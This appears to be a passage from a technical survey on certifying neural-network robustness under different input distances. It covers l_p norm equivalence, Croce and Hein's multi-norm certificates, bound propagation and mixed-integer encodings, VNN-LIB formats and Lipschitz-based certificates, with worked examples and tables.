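The inequalities imply that if a network is robust at x for some ε > 0 in one l_p norm, then it is robust at x for some positive ε' ≤ ε in every other l_p norm. The same holds for any two norms on R^n. Their ratio is continuous and positive on the l_2 unit sphere, so it has a minimum and a maximum there, and these serve as the constants in the corresponding inequalities.

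Robustness for some ε > 0 is a very weak property. Any network with continuous scores has it at every input where one class scores strictly highest, even if the nearest adversarial example is visually indistinguishable from that input. It is more useful to know whether a network is robust at a particular ε, and a network can be robust at that ε under one norm but not under another.

Lipschitz continuity follows the same pattern. Whether a function is Lipschitz continuous does not depend on the norms, but its Lipschitz constant does. On MNIST images, a constant L for the l_∞ input distance also holds for l_2, while a constant L for l_2 may have to be increased to as much as 28L for l_∞.

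The choice of norm also affects what one can express. Albarghouthi gives the example of a white dot appearing on a dark image. If one pixel goes from 0 to 1, the distance is 1 in both l_2 and l_∞. But the l_∞ ball of radius 1 contains every possible image, because no pixel can change by more than 1. The l_2 ball of radius 1 also contains the image with the dot, but it limits how much the other pixels can change. For example, if all 784 pixels change equally, each can change by at most 1/28.

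The norm can affect how large a network must be. Kim, Moon and Yun (2025), in *The Cost of Robustness*, study networks that must give each of N training points its correct label throughout a ball around it. The ratio ρ is the ball's radius divided by half the smallest distance between differently labelled points, so balls of different classes almost touch when ρ is close to 1. In l_2, they prove that some datasets with d coordinates require at least ρ²·min(N − 1, d) units in the first hidden layer. In l_∞, the corresponding bound is min(N − 1, d) for every ρ between 1/2 and 1. For 1,000 images of 784 pixels and ρ = 0.6, the bounds are 283 units in l_2 and 784 in l_∞. Both are lower bounds for the worst dataset, so 283 units may not be enough in l_2.

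### Guarantees in every l_p norm from two of them

Certificates in two norms can together guarantee more than either does alone. In *Provable robustness against all adversarial l_p-perturbations for p ≥ 1*, Croce and Hein (2019) derive a guarantee for every p between 1 and ∞ from one in l_1 with radius ε_1 and another in l_∞ with radius ε_∞. They assume that neither ball contains the other, which means that ε_1 lies between ε_∞ and n·ε_∞.

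How much follows depends on the classifier. For l_2, their three bounds are

```
norm inequalities alone:       max(ε_∞, ε_1/√n)
any classifier:                √(ε_∞² + (ε_1 − ε_∞)²/(n − 1))
affine classifier:             ε_1 / √(ε_1/ε_∞ − α + α²)
```

where α is the fractional part of ε_1/ε_∞. An affine classifier is one whose scores are linear functions of the input plus constants. The table gives the three bounds for the radii that Croce and Hein used on MNIST, and for the linear model g(x) = 2x_1 + x_2 − 1 at (1, 1), whose exact radii are 1 in l_1 and 2/3 in l_∞.

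| Bound on the l_2 radius | Linear model, n = 2, ε_1 = 1, ε_∞ = 2/3 | MNIST, n = 784, ε_1 = 1, ε_∞ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Norm inequalities alone | 0.707 | 0.100 |
| Any classifier | 0.745 | 0.105 |
| Affine classifier | 0.894 | 0.316 |

For an arbitrary classifier, the two certificates cover only the union of the two balls. On MNIST, the smallest change, in l_2 norm, that leaves this union has length 0.105 and changes one pixel by 0.1 and each of the other 783 by about 0.001. A classifier could satisfy both guarantees and still change its decision just beyond that point, so no better l_2 bound is possible without further assumptions.

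An affine classifier cannot behave in this way. The region where it predicts a given class is bounded by flat planes, so it is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. If the region contains both balls, it must also contain their convex hull, the smallest convex set around them. The shortest way out of the hull is to change ten pixels by 0.1 each, which has an l_2 length of 0.316. In general, this length is close to √(ε_1·ε_∞) and does not depend on the number of pixels n, whereas the bound for an arbitrary classifier falls towards ε_∞ as n grows.

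In the two-dimensional example, the affine bound is the model's exact l_2 radius, 2/√5. The l_1 and l_∞ balls touch the decision line at different points, so an edge of their convex hull lies along that line.

ReLU networks are not affine, but they divide the input space into polytopes, regions with flat faces, and are affine on each. Croce and Hein compute the distance from x to every face of its polytope and to every decision plane within it, once in l_1 and once in l_∞. The smallest distance in each norm takes the place of ε_1 and ε_∞ in the affine bound. For a general p, with 1/p + 1/q = 1, the bound is

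```
l_p radius ≥ ε_1 / (ε_1/ε_∞ − α + α^q)^(1/q).
```

The argument applies only within the polytope. Ordinary networks have many faces close to each input, so the resulting radius is usually small. Croce and Hein therefore add a training penalty, MMR-Universal, that pushes the nearest faces and decision planes away from the training images in both norms.

They then counted the test images that were misclassified or that existing verifiers could not certify in all three of l_1, l_2 and l_∞. They compared ordinary training and nine methods designed for robustness, most of them against a single norm. The figures are percentages, and the certification figures come from the first 1,000 test images.

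| Dataset | Test error, ordinary training | Test error, MMR-Universal | Wrong or uncertified, MMR-Universal | Wrong or uncertified, best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.85 | 3.04 | 20.8 | 99.9 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 9.32 | 18.57 | 52.9 | 86.8 |
| German traffic signs | 6.77 | 15.98 | 52.4 | 80.9 |
| CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) | 23.29 | 46.96 | 64.6 | 98.0 |

Certification improves greatly, but the network makes twice as many errors on CIFAR-10 as under ordinary training. A high figure in the last column doesn't mean that attacks succeed. On MNIST, a network trained against l_∞ attacks had no image certified in all three norms, yet it misclassified only 4.7% of images before or after the attacks, compared with 12.4% for MMR-Universal. The penalty made robustness easier to prove, but the MNIST network trained with it was not the most resistant to attacks.

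The experiments also confirm that the l_1 and l_∞ balls pose different threats. When Croce and Hein attacked normally trained networks within each ball separately, none of the adversarial examples they found in one ball lay in the other.

The convex hull argument later led to a form of adversarial training, in which a network learns from attacked images, that needs less computation. *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single l_p-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning* (2021) describes a method that trains against the two extreme norms, l_1 and l_∞, and relies on the convex hull argument to cover those in between. The method uses only one of the two norms for each batch of images. Croce and Hein report in *Adversarial Robustness via Quick Fine-Tuning of Robust Classifiers* that this takes as much computation as training against one norm, while earlier methods for several norms take two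 to three times as much. The method is a heuristic for deep networks because the proof covers only affine classifiers.

### Which metrics come from norms

A metric d on R^n comes from a norm exactly when it has two further properties, for all vectors x, y and z and every number a:

```
translation:   d(x + z, y + z) = d(x, y)
scaling:       d(ax, ay) = |a|·d(x, y)
```

Every norm metric has both, because (x + z) − (y + z) = x − y and ||ax − ay|| = |a|·||x − y||. For the converse, define ||v|| = d(v, 0). Translating by −y gives d(x, y) = d(x − y, 0) = ||x − y||, so this length does produce d. It is zero only for the zero vector because d is a metric, and it scales correctly by assumption. The triangle inequality follows from the one for d:

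```
||u + v|| = d(u + v, 0) ≤ d(u + v, v) + d(v, 0) = ||u|| + ||v||.
```

Neither property implies the other. The Hamming distance is unchanged by translation but does not scale. On the real line, let d(x, y) = |x| + |y| for different x and y. This metric scales but changes under translation. Its ball of radius 1 around 0 is the interval from −1 to 1, while the ball of the same radius around 5 contains only the number 5.

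A norm's balls have the same shape around every input because translation preserves distances, and the same shape at every radius because distances scale with the vectors. The ball of radius 1 around 0 therefore determines the whole norm.

Proofs often use the scaling property implicitly. Kim and colleagues state their results in terms of the ratio ρ alone, which they justify by multiplying every data point by a constant c. All distances grow by the factor c, and the network f(x/c) is robust on the new data with a radius c times as large. This network has the same number of parameters, since only the first layer's weights change. Under a metric without the scaling property, ρ could change when the data is scaled, and the argument would fail.

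### Which sets are norm balls

One can also start from the neighbourhood and ask whether it is the ball of some norm. Let K be the set of allowed changes to an input. K is the unit ball of a norm exactly when it is closed, bounded, convex, symmetric (if it contains v, it also contains −v) and has interior, which means that it contains a small ball around 0. The norm is then

```
||v||_K = the smallest t ≥ 0 such that v is in tK,
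```

where tK is K enlarged by the factor t. Each condition has a purpose:

- Interior makes every length finite, because a large enough t reaches any vector.
- Boundedness gives every non-zero vector a positive length.
- Symmetry gives v and −v the same length.
- Convexity gives the triangle inequality.
- Closedness ensures that the ball of radius 1 is K itself, including its edge.

The convexity step takes one line. If u is in sK and v is in tK, with s and t positive, then

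```
(u + v)/(s + t) = s/(s + t)·(u/s) + t/(s + t)·(v/t)
```

is a weighted average of two points of K, so it is in K, and u + v has length at most s + t. In the other direction, the triangle inequality makes every norm ball convex, a fact that Davenport and Romberg list among the basic examples in their lecture notes on convexity.

Many norms outside the l_p family fit this description. If pixel i may change by up to a_i in either direction, the neighbourhood is a box and the norm is the largest value of |v_i|/a_i. An ellipsoid centred at 0 also defines a norm, and so does Croce and Hein's convex hull. For these norms, an affine classifier's exact radius is still its margin divided by a dual norm, which is the largest value of w·v over K. For the hull, the dual norm is the larger of ε_1·||w||_∞ and ε_∞·||w||_1. In the two-dimensional example, both terms and the margin equal 2, so the radius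 is 1.

Other neighbourhoods fail one or more of the conditions:

- The union of the l_1 and l_∞ balls is not convex when neither contains the other.
- A box whose upper and lower limits differ is convex but not symmetric.
- If all uniform changes in brightness are allowed, however large, K is unbounded.
- If uniform changes up to a limit are the only ones allowed, K is a line segment, which has no interior in R^n for n > 1.

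*Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of l_0 Attacks* (2025) studies neighbourhoods in which a limited number of pixels may change to any value in range. These neighbourhoods are not convex. If an image has two mid-grey pixels and either one, but not both, may change, the neighbourhood is a cross, and its convex hull is a diamond, which is an l_1 ball. For a larger greyscale image whose pixels are all mid-grey, the hull is the part of an l_1 ball that lies within the pixel range, which is also the ball of a norm.

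These conditions apply to a single neighbourhood. If the set of allowed changes differs between inputs, each set may be a norm ball, but no single norm describes them all.

### Two metrics on the real line that are not norms

Since every norm on the real line is a multiple of |x|, one might expect every metric there to give the usual definition of robustness too. The metric d(x, y) = |x³ − y³| does not. It is a metric because different numbers have different cubes, so it is the ordinary distance between cubes. For ε = 0.5, the ball around 1 contains the numbers whose cubes lie between 0.5 and 1.5, and the ball around 0 those whose cubes lie between −0.5 and 0.5:

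```
ball around 1:   about [0.794, 1.145]
ball around 0:   about [−0.794, 0.794]
```

The second interval is about 4.5 times as long as the first. The first extends 0.206 below 1 but only 0.145 above it, so it isn't a ball around 1 in any norm. Around 10, the ball of the same radius extends less than 0.002 in either direction.

Unlike any norm on the line, this metric can reverse which of two inputs a classifier is more robust at. Suppose a classifier changes class at 0.85. In ordinary distance, the input 0.65 is 0.20 from the boundary and the input 1 is 0.15 from it, so the classifier is more robust at 0.65. Under the cubic metric, the distances are about 0.34 and 0.39, so the classifier is more robust at 1.

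The metric d(x, y) = |x − y|/(1 + |x − y|) is closer to a norm. It is a rescaling of the ordinary distance and is unchanged by translation. For ε < 1, its balls are ordinary intervals centred on the input:

```
|x − y|/(1 + |x − y|) ≤ ε   exactly when   |x − y| ≤ ε/(1 − ε).
```

Classification robustness at ε = 0.5 is therefore the same as ordinary robustness at radius 1. Because the metric does not scale linearly with ordinary distance, the ordinary radius rises to 9 at ε = 0.9 and 99 at ε = 0.99. At ε = 1 the ball contains the whole line, because the distance between any two numbers is less than 1, so only a classifier that gives every number the same class is robust at that radius.

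Changing the input distance can change Lipschitz robustness even for small ε. With the ordinary distance between outputs, the function f(x) = x has Lipschitz constant 1 under the ordinary input distance. Under the bounded metric, the Lipschitz constant L must be at least 1/(1 − ε) on a ball of radius ε, and no finite L works for all pairs of numbers. Under the cubic metric or a squared distance, no finite L works at the input 0 for any positive radius.

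Both metrics still agree with the norms on whether a classifier is robust at x for some ε > 0. Two distances agree on this whenever every ball around x in either distance contains a ball around x in the other. The metric that puts any two different numbers at distance 1 doesn't meet this condition, and every classifier is robust at radius 1/2 under it.

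## What verification algorithms need from the neighbourhood

Most verifiers work with a description of the ball that suits their calculations, such as an interval for each coordinate or a list of linear inequalities, and never evaluate a distance function. Whether a method can handle a new distance therefore depends on the steps that use the neighbourhood.

### Interval and linear bound propagation

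Interval propagation, the simplest kind of bound propagation, computes each unit's lower and upper limits from those of the units before it. For a weighted sum, the lower limit combines the lower limits of inputs with positive weights and the upper limits of inputs with negative weights. A ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so applying it to the input's limits gives the output's limits. The calculation starts from a box, meaning one interval per input coordinate. An l_∞ ball is already a box, but a neighbourhood of any other shape must first be enclosed in one.

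Linear bound propagation gives each unit two linear functions of the input, one that stays below the unit's value throughout the neighbourhood and one that stays above it. A ReLU whose input h can range from l < 0 to u > 0 is not linear, so the method uses

```
α·h ≤ ReLU(h) ≤ u·(h − l)/(u − l),   for any α from 0 to 1.
```

*DeepPoly* and *CROWN* are well-known methods of this kind. According to *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026), CROWN's successors tune the slopes α by gradient descent, and tools based on bound propagation have won every recent VNN-COMP, the field's annual competition.

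The neighbourhood enters this calculation twice. To find l and u for a hidden unit, the method minimises and maximises a linear function over the neighbourhood. At the end, it minimises a linear lower bound on the margin, w·x' + b. Kwiatkowska and Zhang note that these problems have closed-form solutions for norm balls. For the l_p ball of radius ε around x, the minimum is

```
w·x + b − ε·||w||_q,
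```

with the same dual norm as for a linear model.

Kwiatkowska and Zhang work through a small network on the square where both inputs lie between −1 and 1. Its first layer computes h_1 = ReLU(x_1 + x_2) and h_2 = ReLU(x_1 − x_2), and the next layer uses the sum h_1 + 3h_2. Interval propagation puts h_1 and h_2 between 0 and 2, so the sum is at most 8. Linear propagation gives

```
h_1 ≤ (x_1 + x_2)/2 + 1
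h_2 ≤ (x_1 − x_2)/2 + 1
h_1 + 3h_2 ≤ 2x_1 − x_2 + 4 ≤ 7.
```

The true maximum is 6, at (1, −1). The same calculation gives smaller linear bounds for the l_2 and l_1 balls of radius 1, because both the ranges of the hidden units and the final maximum shrink. The interval bound stays at 8, because all three balls have the same smallest enclosing box.

| Ball of radius 1 around (0, 0) | Interval bound | Linear bound | True maximum |
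|---|---|---|---|
| l_∞ | 8 | 7 | 6 |
| l_2 | 8 | 5.06 | 4.47 |
| l_1 | 8 | 4 | 4 |

### The minimum over any set

Linear bound propagation thus needs only one operation from a neighbourhood S: given a weight vector w, find the minimum of w·x' over all x' in S. Maximising w·x' is the same as minimising −w·x' and changing the sign. The closed form for l_p balls is a special case, and many other sets have an equally simple answer:

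| Neighbourhood S | Minimum of w·x' over S |
|---|---|
| l_p ball around x | w·x − ε·‖w‖_q |
| Finite set of points | The smallest of the values w·x' |
| Zonotope: all points c + Σ e_j·v_j with each e_j between −1 and 1 | w·c − Σ\|w·v_j\| |
| Set described by linear inequalities | The solution of a linear program |
| At most k coordinates of x changed, each within its range | w·x minus the k largest reductions that single coordinates can give |
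| Union of several sets | The smallest of their minima |

If the exact minimum is hard to compute, any lower bound on it still gives a sound certificate.

The minimum of a linear function over S equals its minimum over the convex hull of S. Every point of the hull is a weighted average of points s_1, ..., s_k in S, with non-negative weights λ_i that sum to 1, so

```
w·(λ_1·s_1 + … + λ_k·s_k) = λ_1·(w·s_1) + … + λ_k·(w·s_k) ≥ min over S of w·x'.
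```

The hull contains S, so its minimum cannot be larger either. Replacing a non-convex neighbourhood with its hull therefore costs a linear model nothing.

For a nonlinear network, replacing S with its convex hull can make certification fail. Let S contain only −1 and 1, and let the margin be |x| − 0.5, which a network can compute as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) − 0.5. The margin is 0.5 at both points of S, but it is −0.5 at 0, which lies in the hull. Standard linear bounds for the two ReLUs hold on the whole interval from −1 to 1, so the resulting lower bound on the margin is at most −0.5 at 0. Because this bound is linear, its value at 0 is the average of its values at −1 and 1, so it is also at most −0.5 at one or both of those points. The proof therefore fails for every choice of the slopes α. Checking −1 and 1 separately avoids this problem, because each ReLU is then linear on the set being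 checked.

### Three points that defeat boxes and balls

Even a linear model can lose a certificate if the neighbourhood is replaced by something larger than its hull. Take the earlier model g(x) = 2x_1 + x_2 − 1 at the input (1, 1), and suppose that the only other inputs that should receive the same class are (0.4, 1.6) and (1.8, 0). The neighbourhood is

```
S = {(1, 1), (0.4, 1.6), (1.8, 0)}
```

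and the margins are 2, 1.4 and 2.6. The model is robust on S, with a minimum margin of 1.4.

A tool that accepts only boxes has to check all points with x_1 between 0.4 and 1.8 and x_2 between 0 and 1.6. The corner (0.4, 0) has a margin of −0.2, but it lies outside S because no point of S has both the smallest first coordinate and the smallest second coordinate. Balls centred at (1, 1) do worse. They need radii of 1.8 in l_1, 1.28 in l_2 and 1 in l_∞ to include (1.8, 0), but the model's safe radii are 1, 0.894 and 0.667.

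| Set checked | Smallest margin | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The three points | 1.4 | Proved |
| Their convex hull, a triangle | 1.4 | Proved |
| Smallest enclosing box | −0.2 | Not proved |
| Centred l_∞ ball, radius 1 | −1 | Not proved |
| Centred l_2 ball, radius 1.28 | −0.86 | Not proved |
| Centred l_1 ball, radius 1.8 | −1.6 | Not proved |

A complete verifier doesn't help if it is given the box. It would correctly report (0.4, 0) as a counterexample for the box, but that point isn't in S. Completeness applies only to the set the verifier is given, so the user has to check whether a reported counterexample belongs to the original neighbourhood.

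One extra inequality is enough to repair the box. All three points satisfy x_1 + x_2 ≥ 1.8, and within the box this implies

```
g(x) = (x_1 + x_2) + x_1 − 1 ≥ 1.8 + 0.4 − 1 = 1.2.
```

*Clip-and-Verify* (2025) describes two fast algorithms that use linear constraints like this one in bound propagation. One uses them to shrink the box, but it could not do so here because every side still contains a point that satisfies the inequality. The other uses them directly to tighten linear bounds, as in the calculation above. The method takes its constraints from branch and bound, which splits a verification problem into smaller ones, but the same arithmetic works for constraints that describe a neighbourhood.

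### Constraint solvers

A constraint solver looks for a counterexample by treating the network, the neighbourhood and the negated property as one system of constraints. If the system has no solution, the property holds. In the mixed-integer encoding that Kwiatkowska and Zhang describe, a ReLU with input h between l and u and output z becomes

```
z ≥ 0,   z ≥ h,   z ≤ u·δ,   z ≤ h − l·(1 − δ),   δ is 0 or 1.
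```

If δ = 0, these inequalities force z = 0, and if δ = 1, they force z = h. Everything is linear except the requirement that δ be 0 or 1.

The neighbourhood should have the same form. An l_∞ ball needs two inequalities per coordinate. An l_1 ball needs an extra variable t_i for each coordinate, with t_i ≥ x'_i − x_i and t_i ≥ x_i − x'_i, and the t_i must sum to at most ε. No finite list of linear inequalities describes an l_2 ball exactly in two or more dimensions, so it needs a quadratic constraint. The three-point set needs three more 0–1 variables that sum to 1, each of which selects one point. A mixed-integer solver can therefore handle this set exactly, although it is not a ball of any norm.

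### Complexity

Wurm proves that for networks with piecewise linear activations, such as ReLU, classification, standard and Lipschitz robustness are all in co-NP under the l_1 and l_∞ distances. A yes-or-no problem is in co-NP if every "no" has a short certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time. Wurm's certificate specifies which linear piece of its activation each unit uses and which output condition fails. Using the counterexample itself as the certificate would require first proving that some counterexample has a short description. With the pieces fixed, the network is linear, and linear inequalities also describe the ball, so a linear program can determine in polynomial time whether a counterexample exists on those pieces.

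For ReLU networks, Wurm also shows that the three problems are co-NP-complete in l_∞. If all activations are the identity, the problems can be solved in polynomial time in l_1 and l_∞. The difficulty thus comes from the number of combinations of linear pieces, which can grow exponentially with the number of ReLUs.

The proof fails for l_2 because the ball adds a quadratic inequality, but it can be repaired for classification robustness. With the pieces fixed, the inputs that violate the property form a polytope, though ties need some care. Finding the point of a polytope closest to x in l_2 is a convex quadratic program, which can be solved exactly in polynomial time. Comparing that distance with ε shows whether the polytope contains a counterexample, so l_2 classification robustness is also in co-NP. Wurm suggests that a general l_p norm raises the complexity from NP to that of deciding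 whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution, which is presumably a large increase, but the failure of the original proof doesn't show that l_2 robustness is harder.

Wurm's argument also covers unions of sets described by linear inequalities, because the certificate can include a label for the set that contains the counterexample. The union can contain exponentially many sets, provided each has a short label from which its inequalities are easy to write down. For example, 20 coordinates that can each take five values have about 95 trillion combinations, but a list of 20 values identifies any one of them. Large discrete neighbourhoods can therefore stay in the same complexity class as l_∞ balls, even though listing all their points is impractical.

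### Adding layers to change the neighbourhood

Wurm also shows how to turn robustness on one ball into robustness on another by changing the network. Suppose a small ball lies inside a larger one, and a map T has two properties:

- it leaves every point of the small ball where it is;
- it sends every point of the larger ball into the small one.

Placing T in front of the network N gives a new network that computes N(T(x')). If N misclassifies a point in the small ball, the new network misclassifies the same point. If N is robust on the small ball, the new network is robust on the larger ball. Verifying N on the small ball is therefore equivalent to verifying the new network on the larger ball.

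If T is piecewise linear, ReLU layers can compute it. For an l_1 ball of radius ε around x, let v = x' − x be the change. T goes through the coordinates in order and limits each change to whatever is left of the total ε:

```
r_i = ε − |t_1| − … − |t_(i−1)|
t_i = ReLU(v_i) − ReLU(v_i − r_i) − ReLU(−v_i) + ReLU(−v_i − r_i)
T(x') = x + t
```

The second line limits v_i to the range from −r_i to r_i. Wurm's printed formula, for a ball centred at 0, has a minus sign before the last term, so it would not limit large negative changes.

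In the running example, the linear model is robust on the l_1 ball of radius 0.9 but not on the l_∞ ball of the same radius. The l_∞ ball, a square, contains the point (0.2, 0.2), where v = (−0.8, −0.8) and the margin is −0.4. T keeps the first change, which leaves 0.1 of the 0.9 budget for the second, and returns (0.2, 0.9), where the margin is 0.3. The extended model's margin is at least 0.2 throughout the square. A complete verifier that accepts only boxes can therefore decide l_1 robustness by checking the extended model on the square, although an incomplete verifier may lose precision in the added layers.

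Wurm's two conditions are needed only to relate two balls with the same centre. To verify N on a set S, it is enough to find a map T that turns a box into S and then verify N(T(z)) for every z in the box. This approach often suits image transformations. In a VNN-COMP benchmark called cGAN, T is a neural network that generates pictures of a vehicle ahead. It has five inputs, one for the vehicle's distance and four for other variation in the scene (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). The verifier checks a box in these five dimensions instead of a ball in pixel space, so the guarantee covers only pictures that the generator can produce.

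A continuous map can turn an interval into the path from (0.4, 1.6) through (1, 1) to (1.8, 0), but it cannot turn a box into those three points alone, because the image of a connected set is connected. The linear model's margin rises from 1.4 to 2.6 along this path, so the proof succeeds. For a nonlinear network, the path could pass through another class even if all three points are safe.

Layers can also compute the distance. If a network outputs d(x, x') alongside its class scores, a verifier can search a large box for a misclassified input at distance at most ε. This works for any distance built from operations that the verifier supports, provided the box contains the whole ε-ball. The l_1 distance needs only sums and ReLUs, and dynamic time warping between recordings of fixed length needs only sums, absolute values and minima. An incomplete verifier may still fail to prove robustness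 if it bounds the distance and the scores separately, because separate bounds don't reflect that both depend on the same input.

### What verifiers accept

VNN-LIB is the standard language for describing verification problems to neural network verifiers. The network comes in a separate file, usually in ONNX format. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt et al., 2025) reports that the conditions on inputs and outputs are most commonly linear. It also notes that version 1.0 of VNN-LIB can be very verbose. For a network with 792 inputs, a one-line mathematical definition of robustness takes a couple of thousand lines.

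Version 1.0 already allowed more than one box. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that the competition's input conditions could combine "and" with "or", so a problem could cover several boxes. A single point is a box of zero width, so these conditions could describe the three-point set.

Daggitt (2025), in *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard*, announced the next version in December 2025. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, give its full grammar, which includes "and", "or", comparisons, addition, subtraction and multiplication. Apart from the line that states the version, the running example looks like this, with the margin as the network's only output:

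```
(declare-network g
  (declare-input X real [2])
  (declare-output Y real [1]))
(assert (or (and (== X[0] 1.0) (== X[1] 1.0))
            (and (== X[0] 0.4) (== X[1] 1.6))
            (and (== X[0] 1.8) (== X[1] 0.0))))
(assert (<= Y[0] 0.0))
```

The query asks whether any of the three points has a margin of zero or less. The answer is "unsatisfiable", which proves robustness.

With multiplication, an l_2 ball can be written as a sum of squares that is at most ε². The grammar has no absolute value, and its only variables belong to the declared networks, so writing an l_1 ball directly in n dimensions takes 2^n inequalities, one for each choice of signs. Layers that compute the distance avoid the need for these inequalities.

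A verifier doesn't have to support everything the language can express. Daggitt's announcement describes named fragments of the language and a standard way for verifiers to report what they support. The *VNN-LIB Solver Database* collects these reports and lets users search for tools by the arithmetic they handle, including polynomial constraints.

The 2026 competition was still moving to the new version. Ladner and colleagues report that all 24 benchmarks in the regular track came in both versions, and that tools fell back to version 1.0 when they met constructs they did not recognise. Only four benchmarks, all in the extended track, came solely in version 2.0, and they account for 200 of the competition's 3,618 problems. Good results in the competition are therefore mostly evidence about problems the older format can express.

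Some benchmark designers worked around the limits of the VNN-LIB format by adding layers to the network. In LinearizeNN, the permitted output depends on the input, so its designers added a connection that copies the input to the output, where constraints can refer to both. In ml4acopf, which concerns power grids, the network evaluates trigonometric constraints that VNN-LIB cannot express.

The tools also differ in how they represent sets. Kaulen and colleagues describe CORA and PyRAT as relying on zonotopes, and nnenum and NNV as relying on star sets. A star set is a linear image of a polytope. It can represent the three-point triangle exactly, whereas a zonotope cannot, because every zonotope is symmetric about its centre. Neither can represent three separate points as one set, so a tool that uses either has to check the points individually or include the space between them.

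The exact boundary of the neighbourhood also matters. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that violated the input constraints within a small tolerance. Ladner and colleagues explain that this tolerance enlarges the input set, so a property that holds on the original set can have a counterexample in the larger one. Since 2026, counterexamples have had to satisfy the input constraints exactly.

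### Discrete sets, varying lengths and samples

A small discrete neighbourhood needs no special method, because a program can run the network on every point. But with 20 positions and five choices for each, this would take 95 trillion runs. VNN-LIB 2.0 can describe the set compactly by joining 20 lists of five alternatives with "and", but the verifier must still prove that the property holds for every combination. It can encode the choices with 0–1 variables, or enclose them in a continuous set and risk including points between them that violate the property.

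A random search can find counterexamples in such a set, but a search that finds none, like a failed attack, does not prove that the property holds. SobolBox, one of the 2026 entrants, has a search mode of this kind for networks with binary inputs and outputs. Ladner and colleagues note that this mode never reports a property as proved.

Inputs of varying length are a separate difficulty because VNN-LIB requires every input to have a fixed shape, so one declared input cannot hold both a nine-word sentence and a ten-word one. Albarghouthi explains that a recurrent network, which processes a sequence one element at a time, becomes an ordinary acyclic graph once the length is fixed. A neighbourhood with lengths from 9 to 11 can therefore be split into three problems, one for each length. Alternatively, every sequence can be padded to length 11 with a special symbol, provided the padded network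 gives the same outputs as the original. Neither approach covers sequences of unlimited length.

Some neighbourhoods have no formula. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that the set of inputs a network will meet in use usually has no precise mathematical definition, so people approximate it with small regions around the training examples. A program might also generate harmless variants of an input without describing the full set of variants. A verifier can check the generated variants, or regions around them, but this proves nothing about any other variants.

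Sampling can still support a statistical guarantee. If a network correctly classifies all of 3,000 independent samples from a fixed distribution, its error probability under that distribution is below about 0.1%, with 95% confidence. Two of the 2026 entrants, NNV and n2v, include methods based on conformal prediction, which also gives probabilistic guarantees. Such guarantees depend on how the samples are drawn, and they allow the network to misclassify some inputs in the neighbourhood.

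## Certificates that work for any distance

Most certification tools start from an l_p ball, but three kinds of proof need no norm. The first bounds how fast the margin can change, the second shows that the ball defined by the new distance lies inside a set already known to be safe, and the third uses symmetries of the model.

### A limit on how fast the margin changes

Let y be the class that a network predicts at x, and let m(x') be the score of y at x' minus the highest other score there. The network predicts y wherever m is positive. Suppose that a constant L satisfies

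```
m(x) − m(x') ≤ L·d(x, x')   for every input x'.
```

Then m(x') is at least m(x) − L·d(x, x'), which is positive whenever d(x, x') < m(x)/L, so the predicted class cannot change within that distance. The proof uses none of the metric axioms, so d may be asymmetric, violate the triangle inequality or be zero for different inputs. For the linear model at (1, 1), L = 3 in l_∞ gives a certified radius of 2/3, which is exact.

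Brau and colleagues state a version of this certificate for networks whose whole score vector is Lipschitz. If the scores change by at most L times the input distance, measured in l_p, the certified radius is

```
m(x) / (L·2^(1/q)),   where 1/p + 1/q = 1.
```

The extra factor comes from Hölder's inequality. The difference between two scores is the dot product of the score vector and a vector with one 1, one −1 and zeros elsewhere, whose l_q norm is 2^(1/q). The factor is 1 when changes in the scores are measured in l_1, √2 in l_2 and 2 in l_∞. Because it depends only on this choice of norm, the input distance can be anything. Brau and colleagues remark that the derivation doesn't require the inputs to be images or their distance to be an l_p norm, and they cite an application to edit distance on text.

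The difficulty lies in finding L. If two inputs are at distance zero but have different margins, no finite L exists. Otherwise, the usual approach bounds each layer separately. This requires a distance d_k on the outputs of every layer k, with d_0 = d on the inputs:

```
d_k(f_k(u), f_k(v)) ≤ L_k·d_(k−1)(u, v)
L = L_1·L_2·…·L_K
```

Only the first layer's Lipschitz constant has to be computed with the unusual distance. Later layers can use l_2, where a linear layer's constant is the largest singular value of its weight matrix and a ReLU's constant is 1.

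The product of the layers' constants can be far larger than the true constant of the whole network. Suppose one layer multiplies the first coordinate by 10 and the second by 0.1, and the next layer does the reverse. Together they leave the input unchanged, so the true constant is 1, but the product is 10 × 10 = 100. The certified distance is then 100 times smaller than the true constant would allow.

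Designers therefore build networks whose layers all have Lipschitz constants of at most 1. Brau and colleagues describe three ways to do this. A training penalty can push weight matrices towards orthogonal ones, which preserve l_2 length, a formula can convert unrestricted parameters into weights that meet the bound, or the optimiser can search only orthogonal matrices. Training must also produce large margins. For one CIFAR-10 photograph, an ordinary network had a margin of 10.2 that fell to zero within an l_2 distance of about 0.07, while a network with constant 1 had a certified radius of about 0.24.

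An L that is too small makes the certificate invalid. The power method, a common way to compute the largest singular value, approaches it from below, so stopping it early underestimates L and overstates the certified radius.

Randomized smoothing gives a Lipschitz bound without analyzing the network's layers. It classifies by majority vote over copies of the input with added Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ. Let P(x) be the probability that the underlying classifier assigns a noisy copy of x to a particular class, and let Φ be the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Then Φ⁻¹(P(x)) changes by at most ||x − x'||_2/σ between inputs x and x', whatever the underlying classifier is. The bound is in l_2 because the noise is Gaussian, and the certificate holds only with high probability because the method estimates P(x) from samples.

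### Why attention is a problem

Attention, the central operation in transformers, replaces each token's vector with a weighted average of all the tokens' vectors. The weights depend on products between those same vectors, and this makes the output arbitrarily sensitive to its input. For example, take three tokens that are single numbers, a, T and −T, and set all the layer's weights to 1. The output for the first token and its slope at a = 0 are

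```
output = (a·e^(a²) + T·e^(aT) − T·e^(−aT)) / (e^(a²) + e^(aT) + e^(−aT))
slope  = (1 + 2T²)/3
```

The slope is 67 for T = 10 and 6,667 for T = 100, so no single L works for all inputs. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review, attributes the failure to unbounded sequence length, but it occurs here with only three tokens. If the token values are bounded, a finite L exists, although it can grow with the square of the bound.

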